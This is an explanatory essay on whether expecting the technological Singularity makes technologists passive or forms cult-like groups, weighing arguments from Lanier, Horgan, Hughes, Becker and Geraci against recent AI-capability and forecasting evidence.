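# Does belief in a coming Singularity make technologists passive or cultish? The arguments and the evidence

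## The belief, the two charges and the counter-claim

The technological Singularity is a predicted point at which machines exceed human intelligence and improve themselves, changing the world faster than people can foresee. A Singularitarian is a person who expects it within decades and, in the narrower sense, works to bring it about safely. Since about 2000, critics have complained that Singularitarians neglect present problems because they are waiting for a much bigger event, and that they form groups resembling cults. Believers tend to answer that the expectation makes them work harder. This dispute is about how the belief affects the people who hold it, not whether the Singularity will happen.

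### Vinge's forecast and Kurzweil's curves

The word "Singularity" spread from *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (1993), a talk the mathematician and science-fiction writer gave at a NASA-sponsored symposium. Vinge predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He described four ways it could happen: a computer "wakes up", a large network wakes up together with its users, an interface becomes so close that the user counts as superhuman, or biology is used to improve the brain.

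The core of the argument is a feedback loop, which Vinge took from the statistician I. J. Good. A machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so it could build a still better successor, and each step would take less time than the last. In the 1960s, Good called this an "intelligence explosion". To suggest how abrupt it might be, Vinge compared it with the arrival of humans. Natural selection tests a change by letting animals live or die with it, whereas people can test it in their heads, thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such tests much faster again would leave humans about as far behind as humans left other animals. Vinge also described what failure would look like. If single neurons compute far more than most researchers supposed, hardware would fall short, its performance curves would level off in the early 2000s, and no runaway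 would follow.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) brought the idea to a wide public, argued mainly from trends. Computing power has grown exponentially, doubling in a roughly fixed time. A quantity that doubles every year grows about a thousandfold in ten years and a millionfold in twenty. Kurzweil extended such curves forward and dated the Singularity to about 2045. Maisonneuve's *The Intelligent Universe*, a magazine portrait of the movement, describes a line running from flint-knapping to the microchip, with the present at its "elbow". An exponential curve has no true elbow. Where it seems to bend depends on the scale of the graph, so a reader in any decade could have felt that the turn was just ahead.

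A trend and a feedback loop are different kinds of evidence. Chips can get steadily cheaper for decades without any machine redesigning itself, and machines could begin redesigning themselves after that trend has slowed.

### Inevitable or steerable

Kurzweil thinks the Singularity is close to inevitable because the curves of technological progress have held through wars and depressions and will continue. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI researcher, thought this missed the point. According to Maisonneuve, Yudkowsky went to Kurzweil's talks in the early 2000s and asked whether the Singularity would be good or bad and what people could do about it, but Kurzweil had no answer. Yudkowsky complained on his mailing list that Kurzweil was using the word "Singularity" to sell a continuation of the last century's progress.

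In Yudkowsky's version, the outcome depends on what people do beforehand. A superintelligent machine built to make paperclips might take people apart for their atoms, without malice, unless its designers had first found a way to give it values compatible with human survival. He called this goal Friendly AI and wanted a vanguard of scientists and rationalists to pursue it. Maisonneuve sums up his quarrel with Kurzweil as "engaged activism versus passive predictivism" and adds that it was also a bid for attention. Maisonneuve's account relies on Yudkowsky's own posts, so it may make Kurzweil seem more passive than he was. The quarrel did not last, and Kurzweil joined Yudkowsky's institute as an adviser and then sat on its board.

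A person can also hold both positions, because one concerns whether the Singularity comes and the other how it turns out. Vinge held both. He thought no government could stop the Singularity, because each advance brings such a large economic and military advantage that a ban only ensures somebody else gets there first. Yet he also wrote that "we are the initiators", and he thought people had some say in how it starts. He proposed practical projects, including chess tournaments for teams of humans and computers. Michael Anissimov, an organiser in the activist camp, also wrote as if the Singularity were inevitable, saying there was probably no choice about taking part in the "revolution". Whether people think the Singularity is inevitable therefore doesn't distinguish activists from spectators, and it is better to ask whether they think anything they do could change the result.

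### Who has held the belief

The first people to organise around the idea were Extropians, futurists of the 1990s who hoped to use technology to extend life and enhance the mind. One of them coined "Singularitarian" in 1991 for anyone who believed in the Singularity. In 2000 Yudkowsky gave the word its activist meaning and co-founded the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He at first wanted to hasten superintelligence, but within eight months he had begun to fear it. Maisonneuve describes the early institute as essentially an email list called SL4, whose few subscribers were Extropians, other transhumanists and a handful of researchers working towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. By 2009 the annual Singularity Summit drew more than nine hundred people. Yudkowsky's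 essays and the forum LessWrong later led to the rationalist community, many of whose members expect AGI soon.

Belief in the Singularity and membership in the movement never matched exactly. Giulio Prisco, a physicist by training, flew from Italy to the 2009 Summit to support the movement. He had just published a post calling himself a Singularitarian who did not believe in the Singularity. Jamais Cascio, who had spoken at the 2007 Summit, expected intelligent machines soon but rejected what he called the "Singularity mythology". Researchers will therefore include Prisco if they count Singularitarians by attendance, and may include Cascio if they count by what people predict.

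The largest concentration of believers today is probably inside the AI companies, though few people there use the term "Singularity". In *Immanentizing the Eschaton, Nerd Edition*, Gilman (2026) recounts how Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a public warning that the industry was racing towards self-improving superintelligence. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, backed him and put the chance of human extinction this decade above ten per cent. Another colleague, Samuel Marks, said that the people closest to the technology were the most alarmed and that competition kept them building. They expect much the same as Vinge did, but with less optimism.

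### Three propositions that evidence could test

The science journalist John Horgan and the virtual-reality pioneer Jaron Lanier are among the critics who have attacked the belief for what it does to engineers. Stated so that somebody could find them false, the two charges and the reply come to this:

1. People who come to expect the Singularity soon do less about present problems than the same people would have done without that expectation.
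2. Groups that form around the expectation become high-demand groups more often than groups of similar age, size and ambition that form around something else.
3. People who come to expect the Singularity soon work harder, or take on harder problems, than they would have done otherwise.

The charge of passivity covers three different responses that need to be measured differently. One is withdrawal, which means doing less overall. To detect it, a researcher would record a person's total effort (hours of paid and voluntary work, courses finished, projects started) before and after their expectations change. Savings are a poor substitute because someone who stops paying into a pension may have given up, or may have put the money into a company.

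Deferral means leaving a particular problem for future AI to solve. People who defer a problem may work as many hours as before, so researchers have to track which problems people work on. For example, they could ask whether a biologist who now expects AGI in five years still starts a ten-year study of ageing, and if not, why not. Some deferral is sensible, as when a laboratory waits for a cheaper instrument. It becomes neglect if the delay does harm, or if nobody has a plan in case the AI comes late.

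Diversion means moving effort from present problems to the expected event, so it depends on how people divide their time, donations and careers. Suppose an epidemiologist leaves malaria research for AI safety and goes from forty hours a week to sixty. She confirms the first proposition, since she no longer works on malaria, and the third, since she works harder than before. Much of the argument between critics and defenders is about whether the new work of people like her is worth more than the old, and more data on their hours would not settle that.

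### What "cult" can mean

Most sociologists of religion avoid the word "cult". In ordinary speech it implies fraud or mind control, people apply it mainly to groups they already dislike, and it covers both harmless eccentrics and groups that have killed their members. Many scholars say "new religious movement" instead, but that term fits poorly for a circle of programmers who mostly profess no religion. "High-demand group" is a more neutral term for a group that claims most of its members' time, loyalty and social life.

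An outsider can check for the features of such a group without judging its doctrine. Members live together, work for one another and have few friends elsewhere. They hand over money, or depend on the group for income and housing. A leader or inner circle rules on private matters such as sex, diet and sleep. Members who disagree in public lose standing, those who leave lose their friends, and the group discourages outside advice, including from doctors and family. These features come in degrees, and army units, monasteries and young start-ups have several of them. The second proposition therefore includes a comparison with other ambitious groups.

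Recent uses of the word often criticise the content of a belief rather than how a group treats people. Maréchal (2026), in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, attacks "cult-like beliefs" about AGI on which, she argues, investors and governments are staking the economy and democracy. Shullenberger (2026), in the Washington Post opinion piece *Silicon Valley has embraced a strange new faith*, attributes a "millenarian pursuit" to the founders of the leading AI companies. The best reply to them also concerns the content of the belief. *Searching for God in Silicon Valley*, in The Free Press, concedes that AI researchers joke at parties about "building God", but reports that none of them means anything supernatural by it and that they want a phrase large enough for what they expect. Evidence about how believers talk bears on cultish thinking, but only weakly on whether their groups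 mistreat people, because a person can hold a faith-like belief alone and a tightly controlled commune can form around a sober forecast.

### How plausible the forecast looks in late 2026

True beliefs can do harm, and false ones sometimes do good. A patient who hears an accurate diagnosis may despair and refuse a treatment that would have helped, while a founder who overrates her chances may build something useful that a realist would never have started. If superintelligence arrives in 2028, inside Vinge's window, that will not excuse a group that cut its members off from their families in 2012. If it never arrives, the safety research that believers did may still be useful. Truth does matter for judging the diversion of effort, because leaving malaria research to work on a danger that does not exist is a loss.

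Belief in a coming Singularity is much less odd than it was. An AI timeline is a person's estimate of when AGI or a comparable milestone will arrive, and much of the current argument about timelines depends on work by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a system's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured in hours of a human expert's work, that the system should complete half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The figure had been about an hour in March 2025. Models lag on work that needs judgment. In the same round of tests, they had to design new evaluations for METR's staff,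 who found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

That is evidence of a trend, but there is less evidence of a loop in which AI speeds up the making of better AI. After four of its researchers had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, METR estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the assessors found most informative. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives more detail and describes a more modest effect. Agents' estimated success on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and humans remained central to the work. Mother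 Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reported that, on a measure close to METR's, OpenAI found only a small rise in its rate of progress. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from such company data that benchmarks overstate what AI can do in real work, and that the gap is widening.

Forecasters draw very different conclusions from all this. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, now expects an AI that can take over AI research to arrive in 2027. Before METR's assessment, one of its members, Eli Lifland, had expected it in about 2030. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, reports the change in *Quickly, There's No Time* and puts the chance of such a system in 2027 at a little under one half. A standing panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with strong records in forecasting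 tournaments, gives much later dates. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked them about a demanding milestone: a commercial system that beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the experts' median date was 2050, with a one-in-four chance by 2039, and the superforecasters' median date was 2047. Multiplied together, the experts' figures imply a chance of about 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050, though this calculation is rough because the figures are medians of separate answers.

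The panel was cautious in earlier surveys too. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the great majority of its forecasts fell far short of what the leaders of AI companies were warning about superintelligence. The 2026 answers date from April and May, before the autumn's results, and one short-range forecast looked low almost at once. The Forecasting Research Institute had asked how long the best 80% time horizon (the same measure as METR's 50% horizon, at higher reliability) would be by the end of 2026, and the median expert said 3.4 hours. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR put Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. A technologist who expects AGI within ten years now holds a minority view among experts, but it is supported by a good deal of data, whereas in 2005 it rested on Kurzweil's curves and Good's argument.

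### Why hard-working believers prove little

Defenders of the belief can point to many Singularitarians who work extremely hard, but the belief may not be the reason they do. Take 200 engineers, half of them driven people who work 60 hours a week and the other half working 40. Suppose that half of the driven engineers, but only a tenth of the rest, come to expect the Singularity, perhaps because driven people like large problems. Even if the belief changed nobody's hours, a survey would find that believers averaged about 57 hours a week and non-believers about 47.

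This is a selection effect, a misleading pattern caused by studying an unrepresentative sample of people or cases. It can also make the belief look more harmful than it is. If despondent people are drawn to forecasts of doom, a survey will link the belief to low effort that was there already. Surveys can also easily miss withdrawal, because people who have given up stop attending the conferences where researchers hand out questionnaires. The kind of person who believes has probably changed too. Joining SL4 in 2001 took an unusual temperament, but an engineer in 2026 may pick up a belief in short timelines from colleagues in the first month of a job. Findings about the early Singularitarians may therefore not apply to staff at today's AI companies.

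To separate the effects of the belief from the traits of the people who hold it, a researcher has to follow the same people as their expectations change, or give a forecast to some people at random and withhold it from others. Neither is easy with whole communities. Most of what the public knows about the alleged cults comes from journalists, who investigate a group after a death or a lawsuit and seldom count similar groups in which nothing happened.

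## How expecting the Singularity could lower or raise effort

### Lanier on tolerating bad software

In *One Half a Manifesto*, Lanier (2000) listed six beliefs that he found common among his colleagues in computing and called them "cybernetic totalism". The sixth is essentially the Singularity, the belief that computers will improve so fast that they overwhelm humanity, perhaps around 2020. Lanier thought this forecast was wrong, but he mainly objected that believers accept obvious flaws in today's software for the sake of a fantasy world that may never arrive.

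His explanation starts from Alan Turing's test, which a machine passes if a human judge cannot tell it from a person. A machine could pass because it had become cleverer or because the judge had become less discerning, and Lanier thought people lowered their standards like this every day. Americans took out loans they did not need because simple credit-rating programs rewarded borrowing. Microsoft Word predicted what its users meant to type, and almost everyone he asked hated it. People are likely to make allowances for such a program if they take it for an early form of intelligence, but will complain if they regard it as a tool.

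Lanier also thought that Moore's Law, the regular doubling of computing power for a given price, made researchers complacent. If chips will soon be a thousand times faster, there seems little reason to understand why a program works badly. His example was software that indexed the files on his laptop, which took about an hour in 1990 but ran overnight in 2000 on a far faster machine, partly because disk capacity had grown faster than connection speeds. Finally, he wrote that "there is no difference between machine autonomy and the abdication of human responsibility." He worried that people who think of technology as developing by itself stop asking who decided to build it.

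Lanier's account is weak evidence about the effect of belief, because he also explained bad software by causes unrelated to AI. Old code is expensive to replace, large programs break when their parts do not quite fit together, and programmers in a hurry leave problems for their successors. A company of sceptics would have the same problems. Testing whether belief makes them worse would require comparing believers with non-believers who worked to the same deadlines, and Lanier had only his impressions of people he knew.

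### Horgan on what engineers leave undone

In a 2008 essay for IEEE Spectrum, John Horgan wrote that scientists and engineers should help with the world's problems instead of indulging in "escapist, pseudoscientific fantasies like the Singularity". He debated Kurzweil at that year's Singularity Summit and reminded the audience that medicine had made little progress against cancer or schizophrenia. Horgan (2025), in *The Singularity Cult*, repeated the line about fantasies and stood by it.

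This argument depends on what the engineers would otherwise have done. A programmer who stops spending her evenings reading about superintelligence might use the time for cancer research or for video games. The argument also assumes that preparing for superintelligence is not work on one of the world's problems, which many believers dispute.

At the Summit in 2008, Horgan treated Singularitarians as a harmless cult for techies. By 2025, he blamed the pursuit of superintelligence for pollution from data centres, lost jobs, surveillance and an arms race. He was now criticising active people for diverting effort and money to the expected event in ways that harm everyone else.

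The charge that expecting the Singularity makes people do less appears most plainly in a Big Think opinion piece about Singularity University, an education programme led by Kurzweil and the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis. Its author had spoken at a Korean technology forum after José Cordeiro, one of the programme's advisers, who promised the audience boundless resources and a chance to live for ever. The author thought this sounded like "a good excuse for young people to do nothing", since other people were going to invent everything. Economists call this free-riding. A listener can reason this way without believing the Singularity is inevitable, as long as she believes her own contribution will make no difference. The author did not find out what anyone in the audience went on to do, and admitted that Cordeiro had also told them to learn English and travel.

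### Hughes's four biases

James Hughes, a transhumanist who ran the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, compared believers in the Singularity with much older movements. Hughes (2008), in *Millennial tendencies in responses to apocalyptic threats*, defined millennialism as the expectation that the present world will be destroyed and replaced with a perfect one. It appears in Christianity, Buddhism and Islam, and he argued that revolutionary socialism and fascism had the same impulse without the supernatural. He thought it distorted people's judgment of catastrophic risks in four ways, which Hughes (2010), in *Problems of Transhumanism*, later restated:

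- over-optimism, which treats utopia as inevitable;
- over-pessimism, which treats catastrophe as certain;
- fatalism, which treats human effort as irrelevant to the outcome;
- messianism, which credits particular people or actions with a magical power to prevent catastrophe and bring about utopia.

Hughes considered Kurzweil over-optimistic and fatalistic. He thought the computer scientist Hugo de Garis, who was certain that AI would eventually cause "mega-deaths", was over-pessimistic and fatalistic. He found messianism among some followers of Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute. Only fatalism leads directly to passivity. A person can be far too optimistic about the future and still work hard for it, and messianism should make people work even harder, though perhaps on the wrong thing.

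Hughes (2012), in *The Politics of Transhumanism and the Techno-Millennial Imagination, 1626–2030*, extended the charge of fatalism from Kurzweil to most Singularitarians. He argued that they believe innovation will proceed whatever anyone does, much as most religious millennialists believe history follows God's plan, and that they dismiss the idea that wars, bans, energy crises or incompetence might stop it. He thought this helped explain why so many were libertarians. If progress needs no collective effort, and governments are too slow to avert a disaster, then politics hardly matters, and only a small group of programmers building the first superintelligence can affect the result. On this account, the same person can see political action as futile and still work hard on software.

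Hughes supported the generalisation with quotations from well-known writers rather than data on ordinary believers' views. A 2007 survey he cited did ask members of the World Transhumanist Association where they expected progress to come from, and more than nine in ten chose human accomplishment over divine intervention. But people who expect engineers elsewhere to do the work would give the same answer as people who feel they have to help. Hughes also quoted a Wikipedia passage, which he guessed a Singularitarian had written, saying that the Singularity differs from the Christian Rapture because people cause it and its nature depends on what they do.

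One of his observations fits the passivity charge better than anything else in the article. More and more Singularitarians were coming to think that unchecked AI would probably end in catastrophe, and it puzzled him that so few had done more than give "a couple of dollars" to research on friendly AI. He was thinking partly of sabotage, since his subject was the risk of violence, and he suggested that the men had not grown up with guns and rarely lived near anyone who shared their views. A simpler explanation may be that many of them held the belief without much conviction.

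Hughes did not want believers to give up the expectation altogether. He thought people who watched for the four biases could use millennialism's energy without being misled by it. Cannon (2008), in *James Hughes on Apocalypticism and Millennialism*, put this into Mormon terms by saying that a believer can read a dark prophecy as a warning meant to make people work to prevent what it foretells.

### Becker on problems left for later

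The science journalist Adam Becker made a newer version of the case in his book *More Everything Forever* (2025). His main charge is that technologists put off dealing with present problems. Interviewed in *Tech Billionaires' AI Space Empire Fantasies* (Takver, 2026), he described an "insidious form of climate denial" in Silicon Valley, where people such as OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, treat global warming as something to sort out once they have built a superintelligence. In Becker's account, they accept the physics but deny that the problem is urgent, and meanwhile burn more fossil fuel to power the machines that are supposed to solve it.

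Becker argues against relying on superintelligence to solve global warming, inequality and the threat of nuclear war. *Adam Becker Takes Aim at Silicon Valley Nonsense* (Hendrix, 2025) quotes a passage from his book that calls them "social problems requiring social solutions". He told Hendrix that engineers already have most of the technology they need to deal with climate change, but that political agreement is missing. He argues that a superintelligence could supply that agreement only by taking over the world, which nobody should want.

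Social and technical problems are less separate than this suggests. Becker himself says that solar power is cheaper and more reliable than ever. Governments can persuade voters to give up coal much more easily when the alternative costs less. He also grants that tools for removing carbon from the air would help. So AI might help a good deal with climate change without solving it. But that is a reason to work on the politics now as well, so it does little to justify putting the whole matter off.

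It is also unclear how much influence Becker thinks the belief itself has. He told Hendrix that the technology billionaires are "true believers", and told Takver that their visions let them justify whatever they already want to do. Tushnet (2026), reviewing the book in *What Happens to a Power Fantasy Deferred?*, likewise calls claims about the far future a justification for spending capital and energy on AI now. Both explanations may be true of the same person, but they lead to different predictions. An executive who became convinced that superintelligence was fifty years away would invest differently if the belief drives the behaviour, but would find another excuse for the same profitable investments if the belief is an excuse.

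### When waiting is the right choice

Leaving a problem for better machines is sometimes sensible, and a calculation from 1999 shows when. In *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, a half-joking paper written in two days, Gottbrath, Bailin and three colleagues at the University of Arizona's Steward Observatory imagined a scientist with a fixed budget and a long computation to run. The computing speed she can buy doubles every 18 months, so she must choose between buying a computer now and taking time off until she can buy a faster one.

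Suppose the job would take *N* months on today's machine and she waits *s* months before buying. The time until she has her answer is

*s* + *N* × 2^(−*s*/18).

Waiting makes the first term larger and the second smaller. The sum is lowest if she buys when the newest machine would take 18/ln 2 months, or about 26, to do the job. She should therefore start at once if the job would take less than 26 months today, and otherwise wait until faster machines have brought it down to 26.

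If a calculation would take 8.66 years on today's computers, a researcher gets the result soonest by waiting three years to start. Computers are then four times as fast, so the calculation takes 2.16 years and she finishes after 5.16 years, three and a half years earlier than if she had started immediately. If she waits about eight and a half years, the calculation takes only two months, but she finishes no earlier than if she had started on the first day.

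All of this depends on the doubling time. *Simulations* (2012), which uses the same reasoning, warns that Moore's Law is an extrapolation that will fail at some point. If speed doubled only every six years, the scientist with the 8.66-year job would gain nothing by waiting, and if she waited three years, she would finish after 9.1 years. If progress stopped on the day she began waiting, she would finish after 11.66 years.

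The formula also leaves out whatever she could have learned in the meantime. An astronomy thesis, *Computational Asteroseismology*, cites the 26-month rule while describing a specialised parallel computer that quickly became outdated. Processor speeds had quadrupled since its builders finished it, and a new machine with 16 processors could match it. But the older machine had already made a new method of analysis feasible, and its builders would not have had those results if they had waited for better hardware.

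A biologist who puts off a study of ageing until AGI arrives is making the same kind of bet with worse information. The Arizona group had decades of data on chip prices, but forecasters disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive. Delaying medical research also means that patients die in the meantime, while the delay the Arizona group described harmed nobody.

### Projects that AI might overtake

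Expecting the Singularity can also change which projects are worth starting. Suppose a reference work or training scheme costs 1 and yields 0.1 a year for as long as it stays useful. Someone who discounts the future at 3% a year values those yields at 0.1/0.03, or about 3.3, which is more than three times the cost. If she comes to believe that AI has a 10% chance each year of making the project obsolete, that risk adds to her discount rate, and the value falls to 0.1/(0.03 + 0.10), or about 0.77. The project is then worth less than it costs, so she doesn't start it. She would break even at a risk of 7% a year, which means an average wait of about 14 years before the project becomes obsolete.

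She can make this choice without being lazy or fatalistic. It is a good one if her forecast is right, but if the forecast is wrong, she has given up a project worth 3.3.

Defenders of the belief can use the same arithmetic to argue that it can raise effort. Suppose another project, also costing 1, would make the arrival of superintelligence go better, and she values that improvement at 3 if the project is finished in time. With a 1% chance of the event each year, she expects to wait about a century, and the project is worth 3 × 0.01/(0.03 + 0.01), or 0.75. That is less than it costs, so she should not begin. With a 10% chance each year, it is worth 3 × 0.10/(0.03 + 0.10), or about 2.3, and she should begin. The nearer expected date makes the reference work less worthwhile but roughly triples the value of preparing. Max More, the philosopher who led the Extropians, held roughly this view in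 2002. In a passage that Hughes quotes, More called a very fast change to a posthuman world highly likely but not inevitable, and said it would take "vast amounts of hard work".

Preparation can come too late, however. If the work needs five years before it does any good, the event may arrive first, and the work's value has to be multiplied by e^(−5 × (0.03 + *h*)), where *h* is the yearly chance of the event. The table shows what happens to three projects as the expected date moves closer. The middle project yields 0.5 a year for three years and then ends.

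| Project (each costs 1) | No event expected | Average wait of 10 years | Average wait of 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yields 0.1 a year indefinitely | 3.3 | 0.77 | 0.19 |
| Yields 0.5 a year for three years | 1.4 | 1.2 | 0.75 |
| Improves the outcome by 3, after five years' work | 0 | 1.2 | 0.20 |

If the person expects no event, she takes on the long project and the short one. If she expects it in ten years, she replaces the long project with preparation and keeps the short one, so she may work as many hours as before. If she expects it in only two years, none of the three is worth the effort. She will then do only work that brings results within months, and if she cannot find enough of it, she will work less.

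The theory therefore predicts that people will change the kind of work they do, but the total amount could rise or fall, depending on factors the table leaves out. A programmer who thinks her skills will be worthless in five years might take a second job while she can still sell them, or cut her hours to spend more time with her children. The effect on saving is similarly unclear, and economists have modelled it separately.

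The most important number in the example is the 3. For a thorough fatalist it is 0, because she believes nothing she does can alter the outcome, so preparation isn't worthwhile however near the date is. This is why Kurzweil and More could expect a similar future and draw different lessons from it. The number can also be too large. A person who thinks her small group may decide whether humanity survives could put it at three million, and a job in malaria research or a sister's wedding would then count for almost nothing by comparison. Hughes's messianism corresponds to a number this large, and it produces extreme effort instead of passivity.

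### Whether talk of extinction crowds out present harms

Since 2023, critics have made a related complaint about public debate, which is that warnings of human extinction draw attention away from the harm AI already does. Becker calls AI overlords and Mars colonies "distractions from the present" in an interview with Singularity Weblog, *Adam Becker on More Everything Forever and Big Tech’s Future Myths*. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstructed this Distraction Argument from an editorial in *Nature*, a blog post by the philosopher David Thorstad and remarks by critics such as the AI researcher Timnit Gebru. It has two premises:

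1. Talk of existential risk has four effects: it increases hype and investment in AI; it lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation; it leads companies to frame public discussion around future risks; and it leads politicians to aim their laws at future systems.
2. If it has those effects, it distracts from real harms that AI causes today.

For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues asked whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone. Funding for generative AI did grow nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they found no evidence that fear of extinction was responsible. They thought it more likely that ChatGPT had prompted both the investment and the fear. More money for AI could also pay for work on present harms.

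They agreed that executives are prominent in the debate and that lobbying for self-regulation could distract from current harms. But academics, politicians and campaigners also signed the best-known statement on extinction risk. Tobacco and energy executives dominated policy debates too, usually by playing risks down, so wealth and position seem enough to explain the prominence of AI executives. Nor do companies always steer discussion away from current harms. Google's chief executive publicly called biased images from its Gemini model "unacceptable", and Google took the feature offline. Whistleblowers accused OpenAI of using restrictive agreements to stop staff from warning regulators. A company that wanted to exploit fears about future AI would have had little reason to silence people who voiced them.

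Their evidence on politicians came mostly from California, where Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems but vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. President Biden's executive order on AI also dealt with bias, fraud and lost jobs. On the second premise, they argued that attention is not fixed, since interest in AI ethics had held steady or grown while interest in existential risk rose. They conceded that some trade-offs were possible, for example between cleaning biased training data and work on more distant dangers.

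This is a good answer to the claim that extinction talk has pushed present harms off the agenda, but it is weaker evidence that there is no distraction at all. It rests on a handful of cases from 2023 and 2024, mostly one or two for each effect. Concern about bias might have grown faster if nobody had talked about extinction. Critics also need only one of the four effects, since any of them could distract people. Risto Uuk, a co-author, works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development, so he has a professional interest in the question. Experimenters have since tested directly whether stories about existential risk distract readers.

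Even a complete answer would not refute Horgan's complaint, because he was talking about engineers, not the public. Newspapers can cover two dangers at once, and governments can regulate both. But an engineer who works on superintelligence has less time for batteries, unless she works longer hours or finds a project that serves both purposes.

### What AI progress has overtaken

Lanier supported his case with predictions about software that have turned out badly. In 2000 he wrote that people had given "absolutely no evidence" that they could write a program to start machines improving themselves, and that, judging by the past fifty years, computers would not become "virtuoso engineers". METR's recent findings on the length of the tasks that models can complete, and on AI's part in Anthropic's research, are strong evidence against both statements. Lanier also mocked colleagues who would set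 up a neural network and wait for Moore's Law to make it big enough to have an insight. Today's systems are enormous neural networks running on hardware that nobody had in 2000, but many researchers also worked on them for years, so the people who merely waited were wrong too.

Lanier's worries about tolerance and responsibility apply even if AI succeeds. People who expect a much better model in three months have a reason to put up with the current one's faults, perhaps a better reason than they had in 2000, because the better model often does arrive. Somebody still has to answer for what a capable system does. If anything, his point about responsibility matters more now that companies let such systems act without supervision.

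Horgan admitted in 2025 that ChatGPT had surprised him, but he still called such programs "automated-plagiarism algorithms". That description is also out of date, because in October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which mathematicians had been unable to settle since 1991. Slow progress against schizophrenia was never a good guide to how fast machine intelligence would improve. Superintelligence is now a real possibility, so "pseudoscientific" no longer fits everyone who prepares for it, and "escapist" fits badly too. Horgan can still argue that cancer or climate change deserves an engineer's time more, but he now has to compare those problems with superintelligence instead of dismissing it, as he could in 2008.

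Becker's argument is less vulnerable to progress in AI. Programmable Mutter's friendly review, *What AI debates have to do with alchemy*, points out that his book is about the idea of AI rather than the working technology. He did tell Hendrix that AGI would not arrive within four years in any meaningful sense, a prediction that has become much riskier. But his argument about climate change starts by supposing that AGI does arrive.

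## Why a shared expectation might produce cult-like groups

### Geraci's "Apocalyptic AI"

People who call Singularitarians a cult usually start with the group's beliefs, which sound a good deal like religion. Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, has made the most detailed comparison. In *Apocalyptic AI* (2008), he identified three features of early Jewish and Christian apocalyptic thought: believers felt alienated in the present world, longed for a heavenly one to replace it, and expected to live there in purified bodies. He found the same three features in popular books about AI, mainly those by Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec.

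Geraci (2010), in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, explained the parallel. In these books, people feel alienated by their bodies because they learn slowly, forget quickly and die after a few decades. "Uploading" their minds into machines would free them, first in robot bodies and later in virtual ones. Moravec and Kurzweil even expected future minds to resurrect the dead by simulating them so closely that the copy would be as good as the original. Kurzweil trusts a law of accelerating returns to bring the new world about, much as ancient believers trusted God's plan.

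Geraci thought Western writers had inherited these hopes from Judaism and Christianity, often without believing in God, and he used Japan as a contrast. In Shinto, man-made objects can have spiritual power, as trees and rivers do, and Shinto priests performed rituals when factories introduced early industrial robots. People there could see robots as sacred without expecting them to end the present world. But Japan differs from America in many ways besides religion, and Geraci admitted that researchers needed far more data. His three features also fit Kurzweil much better than Yudkowsky, who does not expect the first superhuman minds to come from merging people with machines.

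Geraci went on to argue that transhumanist groups are religious, using the historian David Chidester's definition of religion as working out what it is to be human in relation to the superhuman and the subhuman. That definition is broad enough to include the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, which Hughes ran while he was criticising millennialism. A religious group also need not be a high-demand one, and most Methodist congregations are not.

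Geraci's own fieldwork shows that the ideas can spread loosely, reaching many people without their joining anything. In his survey of robotics hobbyists, 30 per cent had read at least one of the books. But when he visited Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute, where Moravec had worked, many people told him they had never discussed Moravec's or Kurzweil's claims.

### The "rapture of the nerds"

Critics often reduce the comparison to a joke about the "rapture of the nerds" or "rapture of the geeks". Many evangelical Christians believe that in the Rapture, Jesus will take the faithful up to heaven and leave everyone else to face a series of disasters. *Will the “Geek Rapture” Nonsense Ever Stop?*, a believer's reply from 2011, called such language a smear and insisted that the idea of the Singularity rests entirely on logic and rationality.

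IEEE Spectrum's *Waiting for the Rapture*, the editorial that opened its 2008 special issue on the Singularity, suggested that believers feared death and so chose dates early enough to save themselves. This may be true of some people who hope to upload their minds, but it can't explain why others expect superintelligence to kill them. An early date is also weaker evidence of wishful thinking than it was in 2008. Assuming that AI surpasses most professionals this century, the Forecasting Research Institute's experts now give a median date of 2050, only five years after Kurzweil's 2045.

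In an essay on the Lifeboat Foundation's site, the science-fiction writer Cory Doctorow wrote that Kurzweil's Singularity had "all the trappings of spirituality", but that he still didn't know whether it was a spiritual belief or a technological one. Horgan was more certain, and in Scientific American's *Singularity Schtick* he wrote of the Singularity "cult" and noted that the word was his own.

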